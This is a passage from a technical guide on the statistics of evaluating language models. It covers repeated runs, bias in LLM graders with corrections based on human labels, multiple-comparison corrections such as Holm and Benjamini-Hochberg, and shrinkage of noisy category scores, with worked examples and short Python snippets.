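### Repeated answers to the same item

A team that can't get more items can run the model several times on each one it has, but this reduces only prediction noise, the variation between runs. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Compared with one answer per item, two answers reduce the variance of the average score by a third, and four reduce it by half. More answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from which items are in the test. If the team's categories had the same mix of difficulty, the standard error would fall from 9.2 points to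 7.5 with two runs and could never fall below 5.3.

Counting every answer as a new item understates the uncertainty. Five runs on 25 items produce 125 graded answers, and entering 60 correct out of 125 into the Wilson formula gives an interval of 39% to 57%, which is far too narrow for 25 items. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, has 225 short scenarios and 6,750 runs per model. The runs used a setting that makes a model answer almost identically each time, so treating them as independent would have made the standard error about 5.5 times too small.

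The right approach is to average the answers to each item first, then calculate the standard error from the 25 averages. An average can be a fraction rather than just right or wrong, so the Wilson formula doesn't apply directly. For scores between 0 and 1, Arawjo recommends an interval that stretches the scale near its ends before calculating, but has not yet published tests of the library's methods for repeated runs.

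### Errors by a model that grades answers

Sampling error shrinks as the team adds items, but grading errors may not. Many evaluations use a language model as the grader. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the grader's errors with two numbers: *sensitivity*, the share of right answers that it marks right, and *specificity*, the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong.

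Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. In a category with a true accuracy of 70%, it will mark an expected 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 69.5% of the answers correct, which is very close to the true accuracy. Now suppose that in one category the model writes its answers in an unusual format, and the grader marks only 70% of the correct ones as correct. The expected score drops to 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 52%. The category appears 17.5 points worse than the others, even though it is no harder. Adding more items would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this bias.

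This can happen even when the grader is accurate on average. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points to a long-known result from epidemiology that the bias in a comparison depends on how the errors differ between groups, not on overall accuracy. If the grader's error rates are the same in every category, real deficits only look smaller. In the example, a grader with the usual rates of 95% and 90% in every category would shrink every difference between categories by 15%.

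Arawjo demonstrates the problem with 860 essays that students learning English wrote on four topics. Six language models graded the essays, and their average scores agreed with human scores well enough to meet a common standard for "substantial agreement". The models' scores differed significantly between three of the six pairs of topics, while the human scores did not differ significantly between any. The models had been a little generous on one topic and a little harsh on another.

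A random sample of human labels can correct this kind of bias. For example, a grader might mark 52% of a category's 500 items right. People then grade 50 of those items, chosen at random, and mark 35 right where the grader marked 26. The grader was too low by 9 out of 50, or 18 points, so the corrected accuracy is 52 + 18 = 70%. This method, called *prediction-powered inference*, also widens the interval to allow for the small number of human labels. In the essay example, a correction based on 30 human-graded essays per topic removed all the false differences.

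The correction gains less precision than the 500 items might suggest. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally informative:

effective labels = L/(1 − r²(1 − L/N))

L is the number of human labels, N is the number of items, and r is the correlation between the human marks and the grader's. In the imagined category r² is about 0.30, so the 50 human labels combined with the grader's marks give about as much precision as 69 human labels alone. Arawjo advises using a grader only if r² is at least 0.4, and recommends at least 30 human labels per group, with an absolute minimum of 15.

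The labels have to come from the category itself, or at least from one where the grader has the same error rates. If the team corrected the 52% score using the grader's usual sensitivity and specificity, the result would be (0.52 − 0.10)/0.85 = 49%, and the category would still wrongly look weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that using one set of calibration data for several models needs justification, and the same applies to categories. Having the grader mark each answer many times can't replace human labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same answer were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, because the grader tends to repeat its mistakes.

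The team's categories have only 25 items each, fewer than the 30 labels, so people might as well grade every item. Regrading the five lowest categories would take only 125 items. This would catch categories the grader marked too harshly but miss weak ones it marked too generously, so the team should also check a random sample from the other 35 categories. The human graders need to be reliable too, since *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that their mistakes carry over into the correction.

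A grader may also find it easier to decide whether an answer is right than to classify how it went wrong. In the study of word problems, Beesetty found that the grading model and native speakers agreed 97.8% of the time on whether an answer was right. They agreed only 50.7% of the time on whether a wrong answer showed the particular failure of noticing a detail and then dropping it. When the same model received the instructions written for the human reviewers, its agreement with a second group of reviewers rose from 52% to 82% on the answers that both could classify. The reported frequency of that failure therefore depended heavily on how the grader's instructions defined it.

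## Correcting for many comparisons

The team flagged every category with 13 or fewer correct answers. A category of ordinary difficulty scores that low 4.4% of the time. If none of the 40 categories were weak, this rule would still flag 40 × 0.0442 = 1.8 of them on average, and the probability of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.9558⁴⁰ = 0.84.

The rule flagged four categories, and the team can't tell from the scores alone which are real weaknesses. A correction for multiple comparisons makes the cut-off stricter to allow for the number of categories examined. The common corrections differ in the kind of error they limit, so the team has to decide what it will do with the results before choosing one.

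### Familywise error and false discovery

A *candidate* is a category that someone examined as a possible weakness, whether or not they report it. The *family* is the set of candidates over which a correction controls errors, here all 40 categories. The *familywise error rate* is the probability of at least one false finding in the family.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a more lenient standard, the *false discovery rate*. If a team reports R weaknesses and V of them are false, the familywise error rate is the probability that V is at least 1. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported weaknesses that are false, V/R, counted as zero when the team reports none.

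A procedure that always reported nine real weaknesses and one false one would have a familywise error rate of 100% and a false discovery rate of 10%. If no category is weak, every finding is false and the two rates are equal. Otherwise, the false discovery rate is the same or lower, so any method that controls the familywise rate also controls the false discovery rate.

For a public claim, the familywise rate is the safer choice. A developer who publishes three weaknesses must be able to defend each one, and a customer may care about only one. The false discovery rate suits a list of leads that the team will check before acting. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of screening chemicals for drug development, where researchers want as many promising candidates as possible without having to follow up too many false ones. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026)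 also recommends false discovery control for exploratory work, and notes that 60 tests with no real effects would produce about three false positives at the 5% level.

The false discovery rate is an average over many uses of a procedure, so keeping it at 10% doesn't guarantee that nine of the ten weaknesses on a particular list are real.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For a familywise error rate of 5% and 40 categories, a p-value has to be 0.05/40 = 0.00125 or less to count as significant. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the chances for each test, so it is at most 40 × 0.00125 = 5%, even if the tests depend on each other.

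Multiplying each p-value by 40 and comparing the result with 5% gives the same answer. The product, capped at 1, is the *adjusted p-value*. The team's two lowest categories each have 12 right and a p-value of 0.0175, so their adjusted p-values are 0.70. The products for the next three exceed 1, so their adjusted p-values are 1, and no category passes the 5% threshold.

Holm's method refines the Bonferroni correction by testing the p-values in order from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The divisor can shrink because once one category has been accepted as a real weakness, at most 39 others could still produce a false finding. In the team's test, the smallest p-value, 0.0175, is above 0.05/40 = 0.00125, so no category is significant under Holm's method either.

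Holm's adjusted p-value for the lowest category is again 40 × 0.0175 = 0.70. For the second category, 39 × 0.0175 = 0.68, but in Holm's method an adjusted value can't be smaller than the one before it, so the second category also gets 0.70.

As *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* explains, Holm needs no assumptions about how the tests are related. It reports every result that Bonferroni would and sometimes more, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except that it is easier to calculate by hand. But the gain is often small. In Arawjo's simulations of right-or-wrong scores, the chance of distinguishing the best model from all the others was 21.0% with Bonferroni and 21.9% with Holm.

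### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. For a 5% rate and 40 categories, it has four steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and number them from 1 to 40.
2. Give the category in position i a cut-off of i × 0.05/40.
3. Find the last position at which the p-value is no higher than its cut-off.
4. Report the category in that position and all those before it, including any that missed their own cut-offs.

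The table compares the three methods on the five lowest categories.

| Right answers | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.0175 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 12 | 0.0175 | 0.00125 | 0.00128 | 0.00250 |
| 13 | 0.0442 | 0.00125 | 0.00132 | 0.00375 |
| 13 | 0.0442 | 0.00125 | 0.00135 | 0.00500 |
| 14 | 0.0978 | 0.00125 | 0.00139 | 0.00625 |

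All five p-values are well above their cut-offs. The other 35 categories have p-values of at least 0.0978, and the Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off never rises above 0.05, so no category is significant under this procedure either.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure gives a smallest adjusted p-value of 0.35, half the Bonferroni figure. If every category were ordinary, an average of 0.70 categories would have 12 or fewer right. Two categories scored that low, and dividing the expected number by the observed number gives 0.70/2 = 0.35. For the four categories with 13 or fewer right, the same calculation gives 1.77/4 = 0.44. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure chooses the cut-off that reports the most findings while keeping this ratio below the target.

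The ratio is useful to a team that only wants leads. By this estimate, up to about 44% of the four flagged categories may be false positives, which might be acceptable if checking each one takes an afternoon. The estimate is cautious because the number expected to score this low by chance is calculated as if all 40 categories were ordinary.

The procedure becomes more lenient when several categories score badly. In the team's test, a single category would pass only with 9 or fewer right. Two categories would both pass if each had 10 or fewer right, and five would all pass if each had 11 or fewer.

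Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate the difference with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients. They look at 15 outcomes, so Bonferroni's cut-off is 0.05/15 = 0.0033. Three results pass it, one for allergic reactions and two for aspects of bleeding. The result for deaths in hospital, with a p-value of 0.0095, does not. But that p-value is the fourth smallest, so its Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off is 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.0133, and it passes.

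The choice of correction can also change a result about language models. *ProactBench* (2026) measures how well models anticipate what a user needs, and tests 36 correlations between benchmark scores across 16 models. Of the six correlations between its Recovery measure and existing benchmarks, three are significant both without correction and under Benjamini-Hochberg, but none is significant under Holm. Readers therefore need to know which correction was used when a result is called significant.

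The original proof of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure assumes that the tests of ordinary categories are independent. This is nearly true for the team's 40 separate categories, but not for categories that share many items.

### Intervals that hold for every category

Intervals have the same problem as p-values. If the team calculates an ordinary 95% interval for each of its 40 categories, on average two will miss their category's true accuracy. The chance that all 40 contain it is only 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%.

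The Šidák correction sets the confidence level of each interval so that the overall level is 95%. For 40 independent intervals, the level c must satisfy c⁴⁰ = 0.95, which gives c = 99.87%. This raises z in the Wilson formula from 1.96 to 3.22. For 12 right out of 25, the interval widens from 30.0%–66.5% to 21.5%–75.6%. The wider interval includes 70%, so the team can no longer rule out that the last-place category is ordinary.

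The Šidák cut-off is 0.00128, almost the same as Bonferroni's 0.00125. The adjusted p-values differ more when they are large. For the lowest category, Šidák gives 0.51, which is the chance that at least one of 40 ordinary categories would have 12 or fewer right. Bonferroni gives 0.70, which is the average number of the 40 that would score that low.

Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction for sets of intervals in evaluations with fewer than 100 items. In simulated comparisons between models, the chance that every interval in the set contained its true value averaged at least 95% for each type of score and sample size. The lowest chance in any single case was 89.7%.

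### Overlapping categories

Many benchmarks give each item several labels. A question might be labeled as contract law, as involving a long document and as involving a table, so its mark affects the scores of three categories. If two labels applied to the same 25 items, the Bonferroni correction would count two tests even though the second adds no new chance of error.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulates comparing four equally good models in pairs, which makes six tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be about 26%. Each model appears in three pairs, so the results are correlated, and the actual rate was 19%. Bonferroni reduced it to 4.2%, slightly below the 5% target. When categories overlap heavily, the corrected rate can fall much further below the target,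 and the analysis then misses weaknesses for no benefit.

The max-T method avoids this by measuring how the whole set of categories behaves under chance. It uses the same kind of shuffle as the earlier simulation of 40 equally hard categories:

1. For each category, divide the deficit by the standard error for a category of that size, and call the result T.
2. Shuffle the 700 right and 300 wrong marks among the items, leaving the category labels in place.
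3. Recalculate T for every category and record only the largest value.
4. Repeat the shuffle and the recalculation 10,000 times.
5. For each category, count the shuffles in which the largest T was at least as large as that category's T in the real results. This share is its adjusted p-value.

*Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction* explains why recording one value per shuffle is enough. The family contains at least one false finding exactly when the most extreme of the ordinary candidates passes the cut-off. If the most extreme result passes in 5% of shuffles, the familywise error rate is 5%.

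Since the labels stay in place, categories that share items also share those items' results in every shuffle. Two identical categories always have the same T, so adding the second never increases the maximum or makes the correction stricter. The team's categories don't overlap, so max-T gains little over Šidák. About half of the shuffles contain a category with 12 or fewer right, so the lowest category's adjusted p-value is about 0.5.

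The division in step 1 keeps small categories from dominating the maximum just because their scores vary more. It is only a rough fix for very small categories, whose scores don't follow a bell curve. A closely related method, min-P, records the smallest p-value in each shuffle instead of the largest T. *Power and Stability Properties of Resampling-Based Multiple Testing Procedures* defines both. *Integration Analysis of Three Omics Data Using Penalized Regression Methods* gives a step-down version in full. It compares the most extreme candidate with the maximum over the whole family, the next with the maximum over the rest, and so on. This refines the basic method much as Holm refines Bonferroni.

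Shuffling all the marks simulates a test in which no category is weak, and the guarantee is most secure in that case. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* says that min-P doesn't generally control the error rate when some effects are real, but *New metrics for multiple testing with correlated outcomes* lists Westfall and Young's methods, which include min-P, among those that still control it. The answer depends on whether a real weakness in one category changes how the scores of ordinary categories vary together. With right-or-wrong marks, it can change this slightly, because the shuffle spreads the weak category's extra errors over all the others.

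The method also needs enough items. Arawjo found that a version using bootstrap samples performed badly on small right-or-wrong tests. With 15 items, its 95% intervals all contained their true values only 78% of the time. A permutation version did better, with a familywise error rate of 4.6% overall, although the rate reached 6.9% with 50 items. Arawjo compared models on shared items, so these results are only a rough guide to comparisons between categories.

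### Alpha-investing and Slice Finder

All of these methods need the full list of candidates at the start. Foster and Stine's *Alpha-Investing* describes a way to test candidates one at a time. The team starts with an error budget, say 0.05, and chooses how much to risk on each test. A test with cut-off *a* reduces the budget by *a*/(1 − *a*) if it finds nothing and adds a fixed amount if it finds something. If the team tests its first category at a cut-off of 0.01 and finds nothing, it has about 0.04 left. If the second category passes and the fixed amount is 0.05, the budget rises to about 0.09, and the team can use more lenient cut-offs in later tests.

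The procedure controls the ratio of the expected number of false findings to the expected total number of findings, a slightly weaker standard than the false discovery rate. You can use it without knowing the number of tests in advance, which helps when new candidates keep arriving.

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents Slice Finder, one of the first model-debugging tools to correct for multiple comparisons. The tool searches for groups of records on which a model does badly, such as everyone with a doctorate, or everyone with a doctorate who works more than 44 hours a week. For each group, it tests whether the model's average loss (a penalty for wrong or overconfident predictions) is higher than on all other records, and it requires the gap to reach a minimum size relative to the spread of the losses. It uses alpha-investing to correct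 for testing many groups.

The second requirement isn't enough by itself. In most of their experiments, Chung and colleagues treated every group as statistically significant to keep things simple. One of the top five groups from a search of about 30,000 census records had only seven people. The group's average loss was high enough to pass the minimum gap, but seven people are very weak evidence of a pattern.

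In a separate experiment on the same census data, Chung and colleagues compared alpha-investing with Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg, using a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They varied the permitted error rate up to 0.01 and measured false discoveries and power. Alpha-investing and Benjamini-Hochberg had more power than Bonferroni, and alpha-investing identified the problem groups slightly more accurately than the other two.

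The results for false discoveries are harder to interpret, so the experiment is better evidence about power. Chung and colleagues plot the false discovery rates without listing them, and their commentary is contradictory. They appear to say in one sentence that the two more powerful methods made more false discoveries than Bonferroni, as the theory predicts, but later say that Bonferroni had a high false discovery rate. They also don't explain how they decided which groups in the real census data were truly problematic.

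The order of the tests is also a problem. Alpha-investing's guarantee requires that the scores under test don't determine which candidate comes next. Slice Finder orders groups by fewest conditions, then by largest size, then by largest measured gap, which depends on those scores. It also stakes its whole budget on each test, on the assumption that the real problems come early.

The team's categories are all the same size, so this order would put the lowest score first. That category's p-value of 0.0175 would be below the cut-off of nearly 5%, so it would pass. That finding would raise the significance level available for later tests, which would help the next category to pass, and the team would end up flagging at least the four categories that it flagged without any correction. To use alpha-investing properly, the team could test the categories in order of how often users send each kind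 of request.

### The cost in missed weaknesses

With 25 items per category, Bonferroni flags a category only if the model gets 9 or fewer right. An ordinary category scores that low 0.045% of the time, so the familywise error rate is about 1.8%, which is below the allowed limit. Raising the cut-off to 10 right would put the rate over the limit, at about 7%.

The stricter cut-off makes real weaknesses much harder to detect:

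| True accuracy | Deficit (points) | Chance of a flag, uncorrected | Chance of a flag, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 27% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 20 | 65% | 11% |
| 40% | 30 | 92% | 42% |
| 30% | 40 | 99% | 81% |

If the model's true accuracy on a category were 50%, the test would miss that category almost nine times out of ten. The true accuracy would need to be around 30% for the test to have a good chance of detecting the category.

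More items would help. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a gap between two models, and points out that a corrected cut-off directly increases that number. With 40 two-sided tests and 80% power, the Bonferroni cut-off multiplies it by about 2.1. The team's tests are one-sided. For a category with a true accuracy of 50%, a similar calculation gives about 35 items without correction and about 82 with it. Across all 40 categories, the total rises from 1,400 items to nearly 3,300.

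The number of items needed per category grows slowly after that. If the family had 80 categories instead of 40, each would need about 90 items instead of 82. Leaving a few candidates out of the family therefore reduces the required sample size only slightly.

### Whether correction hides real weaknesses

These figures support the serious objection that if a model really is bad at several kinds of problem, a correction may hide most of them. Benjamini and Hochberg complained that familywise methods have substantially less power than uncorrected tests, and thought this was probably why some researchers still recommended no correction.

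The objection is strong in one of the two cases consistent with the team's overall spread. If four categories have a true accuracy of 52% and the other 36 have 72%, the uncorrected rule catches an average of 2.3 of the four and adds about one false finding. Bonferroni catches an average of 0.3 of the four, and in 72% of tests it catches none. For a team that intends to check each lead, the uncorrected list is clearly more useful.

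But the team doesn't know it is in this case. If all 40 categories were equally hard, the same uncorrected rule would produce a list in 84% of tests, and every category on it would be a false positive. A correction protects against publishing such a list as a set of weaknesses, and the team can still investigate the four lowest categories, collect more items for them or watch them more closely after release.

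The objection also assumes that people will treat an unflagged category as safe, which would be a mistake with or without a correction. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) guards against this by giving a verdict only if a test had at least 80% power to detect a chosen effect at Holm's strictest cut-off. Otherwise it reports just the estimate and its interval. If the team applied this rule with a 20-point deficit as the chosen effect, its tests would have 11% power, so it would publish the scores with their intervals and no verdicts.

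Some statisticians prefer adjusting the scores with a multilevel model to correcting the p-values. A team that finds Bonferroni too strict can control the false discovery rate, test fewer candidates or collect more items. If it drops the correction, it shouldn't describe the results as if they had been corrected.

### What belongs in the family

The family should include every category the team could have reported if its score had been low enough. The team picked the bottom two categories because of their scores, so the other 38 belong in the calculation too. Counting only those two would give an adjusted p-value of 2 × 0.0175 = 0.035, and both would appear significant.

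Categories that the team looked at and dropped also count toward the family of comparisons. If the team also sorted the items into 12 file formats and 8 length bands, saw nothing interesting and went back to the original 40 categories, the family has 60 members. Because these labels overlap, max-T is a better choice than Bonferroni, but the shuffles have to include all 60 categories.

Automated searches can make the family of comparisons very large. *AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan, 2022) describes a Google system that counts any group with a p-value below a chosen threshold as significant. In one experiment, the system examined 63,861 groups in census data with a threshold of 1% and found 303 on which the model did significantly worse. Even if the model were equally good on every group, about 640 would pass that threshold by chance, roughly half of them for low accuracy. The 303 exclude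 groups contained within other significant groups, so the two counts aren't directly comparable, but many of the 303 could be false findings.

A team can legitimately shrink the family of comparisons by dropping small categories, as long as it sets the minimum size before looking at the scores. The number of items in a category doesn't depend on whether the model got them right, so this choice can't favour low scores. Dropping categories because their scores look ordinary isn't legitimate, because it hides how many comparisons the team made.

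Some categories are too small to be worth testing. At an overall accuracy of 70%, an ordinary category of five items has all five wrong with probability 0.3⁵ = 0.0024. That is above the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.00125, so a category of five could never reach significance. *Network-guided search for genetic heterogeneity between gene pairs* uses this idea, known as Tarone's criterion, to exclude genetic patterns that could never reach significance. In a test with 100 categories, 60 of them with five items or fewer, excluding those 60 would raise the cut-off for the other 40 from 0.0005 to 0.00125. The team should list the excluded categories as untested, since the model could be failing on all of them.

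The family also depends on the claim. The team needs 40 tests to say which categories are harder than the model's average, but 780, one for every pair, to say which categories are harder than which others. Unrelated questions can have separate families. In the heart-attack trial, Benjamini and Hochberg identified 40 hypotheses in four families, and applied their correction to the 15 about events after treatment began. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), which compares language models on questions about time series, designates ten comparisons between its own model and others as its primary family, and reports secondary analyses separately. Such divisions are reasonable if the researchers make them in advance, because afterwards they could choose whichever division favors the result they like.

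Current evaluation software can do some of this counting. The *evalci* library compares every pair of models, within each subset of a benchmark if the user asks, and applies Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg to all the comparisons, including those the user doesn't plan to report. A demonstration with nine models on MMLU made 36 comparisons. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Ordinary tests of those three gaps, calculated from the published accuracies, give p-values between 1.7% and 2.9%, so all three would have been significant without correction. If a user compared the same nine models within each of 40 categories, the correction would have to cover 1,440 tests.

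For one model's weak categories, general statistical libraries are enough. In Python, with the number of right answers and the number of items for each category:

```
from scipy.stats import binom
from statsmodels.stats.multitest import multipletests

p = binom.cdf(right, items, 0.70)
multipletests(p, alpha=0.05, method="holm")
```

Changing the method to "bonferroni", "sidak" or "fdr_bh" gives the other corrections. The function uses the length of the list as the family size, so the list has to include every category the team examined.

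## Adjusting the scores of categories chosen for being extreme

A correction for multiple comparisons can change the conclusion about the last-place category, but it doesn't change the category's score of 48%. The team needs a realistic estimate of the category's accuracy to set a training budget and later judge whether the training worked, and 48% is probably too low.

### The winner's curse

If the team had named one category before running the test, chance would have been about as likely to raise its score as to lower it. But the category with the lowest of 40 scores usually ranks there because of both real difficulty and bad luck, so its score tends to exaggerate the difficulty. This exaggeration in an estimate selected for being extreme is called the *winner's curse*. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) point out in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that it is strongest when many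 candidates are close together, as they are in the team's table.

The earlier variance split gives a rough estimate of how much the lowest score exaggerates a category's weakness. The standard deviation is 11 points for the scores and about 6 for the true accuracies. If both follow bell curves, the lowest of 40 scores will average 70 − 2.16 × 11 = 46%, but the true accuracy of the category with that score will average about 63%. On average, the category will score 24 points below the overall average of 70% when its true accuracy is only about 7 points below it.

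On 25 new items, the team should therefore expect the last-place category to get about 16 right instead of 12. If the model was trained between the two tests, that change alone would look like a gain of about 15 points from the training. A later section describes a published audit in which a selected difference fell from 0.36 to 0.05.

### Moving a score toward the average

*Shrinkage* moves a noisy category score toward the overall average, and moves it further when the category is small. The team can estimate a category's true accuracy from its own score, which is noisy, or from the overall accuracy of 70%, which has little noise but doesn't reflect anything specific to the category. A weighted average of the two can be more accurate than either.

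Let w be the weight on the category's score, A the variance of the true accuracies and V the sampling variance of a score. The best weight follows in three steps:

1. The estimate is w × score + (1 − w) × overall accuracy.
2. Its error has two independent parts. The sampling noise contributes w²V to the average squared error, and the category's real difference from the average contributes (1 − w)²A.
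3. The sum w²V + (1 − w)²A is smallest when w = A/(A + V).

This is the share of the observed variance that is real. For the team, it is 0.0037/0.0121, or 31%. The last-place category's adjusted score is 0.31 × 48 + 0.69 × 70, or about 63%.

The raw scores typically differ from the true accuracies by 9.2 points, the square root of V. Guessing 70% for every category would reduce the typical error to 6.1 points, the square root of A, and using the weighted average reduces it to 5.1. With 25 items per category, the team would therefore do better to assume that all its categories are equally hard than to rely on the raw scores.

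The weight depends on the number of items. The table shows the adjusted score for a category that scored 50%, which is 20 points below average, with the true spread kept at 6 points.

| Items in category | Weight on its own score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 67% |
| 25 | 31% | 64% |
| 50 | 47% | 61% |
| 200 | 78% | 54% |

Shrinkage can therefore reorder a table with categories of different sizes. A category with 5 right out of 10 (50%) has a lower raw score than one with 116 out of 200 (58%), but after adjustment the first is at 67% and the second at 61%. The team's categories all have 25 items, so they get the same weight and their order doesn't change.

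The adjusted score has a typical error of 5.1 points, so a 95% interval for the last-place category runs from about 53% to 73%. By this calculation, there is a 91% chance that the category is harder than average, but only a 26% chance that it is at least 10 points below average.

Those figures treat the 31% as known, but it is an estimate with a 95% interval of about 0 to 58%. The adjusted score would be 70% at the low end of that interval and 57% at the high end, so an interval for the category that included this uncertainty would be wider than 53% to 73%. Estimating the prior distribution from the same data is called *empirical Bayes*. A fully Bayesian analysis also puts a prior on the spread and averages over its plausible values.

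### Using a prediction in place of the average

The overall average is a crude guess for a category that the team knows something about. If the model does badly on long documents in general, a category full of long documents will probably be harder than 70%. The general form of shrinkage replaces the average with a prediction from a regression on the categories' properties:

adjusted score = w × score + (1 − w) × prediction, with w = A/(A + V)

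A is now the variance of the true accuracies around their predictions. An analyst estimates it with the same subtraction as before, but measures each score's gap from its prediction instead of from the overall accuracy. If the true accuracies typically lie 5 points from their predictions, a score from 25 items gets a weight of 23%. A category that scored 48% on those 25 items would have an adjusted score of 57% if the regression predicted 60%, and 69% if it predicted 75%.

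Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested this method on four small language models and a dozen multiple-choice datasets, including MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations. They divided each dataset into subgroups, from 40 to more than 200, using topic labels where these existed and clustering the text where they didn't. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew a small sample from each dataset, estimated every subgroup's accuracy and compared the estimate with that subgroup's accuracy on the full dataset.

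On average, the adjusted scores had a mean squared error about 30% below that of the raw scores and 20% below that of the regression alone. The regression tended to be more accurate than the raw scores in groups of 15 questions or fewer, and less accurate in larger groups. The adjusted scores usually did at least as well as the better of the two. Their intervals were about 20% narrower than Wilson intervals on the raw scores, partly because their coverage was lower. The raw intervals reached their stated 95% coverage, while most of the adjusted ones only exceeded 90%.

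The exception was text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests, where adjusting the scores made them slightly worse. The mean squared error was 0.0010 for raw scores and 0.0016 for adjusted ones, or typical errors of 3.2 and 4.0 points. The regression alone had a typical error of 14 points. BIG-bench's subgroups are mostly large, so the raw scores were already precise, and mixing in a poor prediction added error.

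It's also unclear how much the regression contributed. When Fogliato and colleagues removed one set of inputs at a time, the model's identity and its stated confidence mattered most, while topic descriptions made little difference. The predictions for any one model were nearly the same across topics, so a team that shrinks toward a plain average may get most of the benefit.

More recent work uses a simpler version. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *DIAG*, describe a system that generates mathematics problems to train a model and has to decide which topics to draw from. It scores each topic by how often a problem yields both a right and a wrong answer from the model, since such pairs are useful for training. This is a different quantity from accuracy, but the noise problem is the same, and so is the remedy:

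score = (C + κ × overall rate)/(N + κ)

C is the number of problems in the category that the model got right, N is the number it tried, and κ sets the strength of the shrinkage. The formula comes from the Beta distribution and is equivalent to adding κ imaginary problems answered at exactly the average accuracy. For the team's accuracies, κ would be about 57. The last-place category, with 12 right out of 25, gets an adjusted score of (12 + 40)/(25 + 57) = 63%, the same as before.

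### The subgroup that looks worst

The 30% improvement is an average over all subgroups, but the team cares about the one at the bottom. Medical statisticians worry about the same problem when a drug seems to fail in one group of patients. Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested it directly by simulation in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*.

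In one scenario, Wolbers and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials with 1,000 patients each. Ten patient characteristics defined 25 overlapping subgroups, which contained between 15% and 80% of the patients. The drug worked in every subgroup except one, which contained 30% of the patients and had no benefit. In each trial, they looked at whichever subgroup had the worst estimate. They compared raw estimates with six forms of shrinkage, which differed in how strongly they shrink the estimates and in whether they model one characteristic at a time or all ten at once.

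| | Raw estimates | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-looking subgroup was the one where the drug fails | 51% | 63% to 67% |
| 95% interval contained the truth for the worst-looking subgroup | 81% | 89% to 93% |
| 95% interval contained the truth for the subgroup where the drug fails | 95% | 73% to 93% |

Shrinkage did better than the raw estimates in the first two rows. Raw intervals for the worst-looking subgroup missed the true value 19% of the time instead of 5%, and the mildest form of shrinkage reduced this to 9%. Shrinkage also identified the truly worst subgroup more often, probably because it pulls in the extreme estimates of small subgroups that would otherwise rank worst. A second set of simulations, with 15 subgroups and a different kind of outcome, gave similar results. The raw estimates identified the worst subgroup 70% of the time, compared with 77% to 90% for shrinkage.

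The third row shows the drawback of shrinkage. Where the drug really did nothing, shrinkage pulled the estimate toward the benefit seen in everyone else, and the strongest form made the drug look as if it cut the risk by about a fifth. Shrinkage reduces the error when a subgroup looks bad by luck but adds error when the subgroup really is bad.

Estimates can depend heavily on the strength of the shrinkage. The GALLIUM trial compared two antibody treatments in 1,202 lymphoma patients, and the newer one reduced the risk of progression or death by 34% overall. In the lowest-risk patients, who had only 40 such events, the raw estimate was a 17% increase. The six forms of shrinkage changed this to reductions of between 11% and 32%. All six reversed the apparent harm, but a doctor would interpret an 11% reduction rather differently from a 32% reduction. Wolbers and colleagues recommend reporting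 shrunken estimates next to the raw ones and repeating the analysis with different prior assumptions.

### How certain the ranking is

The team planned to work on the five lowest categories. It can estimate how likely each is to be among the five hardest by drawing from the adjusted distributions:

1. For every category, draw a possible true accuracy from a bell curve centred on its adjusted score, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points.
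2. Rank the 40 draws and note which categories are in the bottom five.
3. Repeat 10,000 times and count how often each category was there.

In Python, with the number of right answers and the number of items for each category:

```
import numpy as np

A, V = 0.0037, 0.21 / items
w = A / (A + V)
centre = 0.70 + w * (right / items - 0.70)
draws = np.random.normal(centre, np.sqrt(w * V), size=(10000, 40))
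rank = draws.argsort(axis=1).argsort(axis=1) + 1
print((rank <= 5).mean(axis=0))
```

The lowest-scoring category is among the five truly hardest in a little under half of the draws. A category picked at random would be among them 12.5% of the time, so the score is informative. The chance that the lowest scorer is the hardest of all 40 categories is only about one in seven. On average, about two of the five lowest scorers are among the five hardest categories, and the other three of the hardest five scored better.

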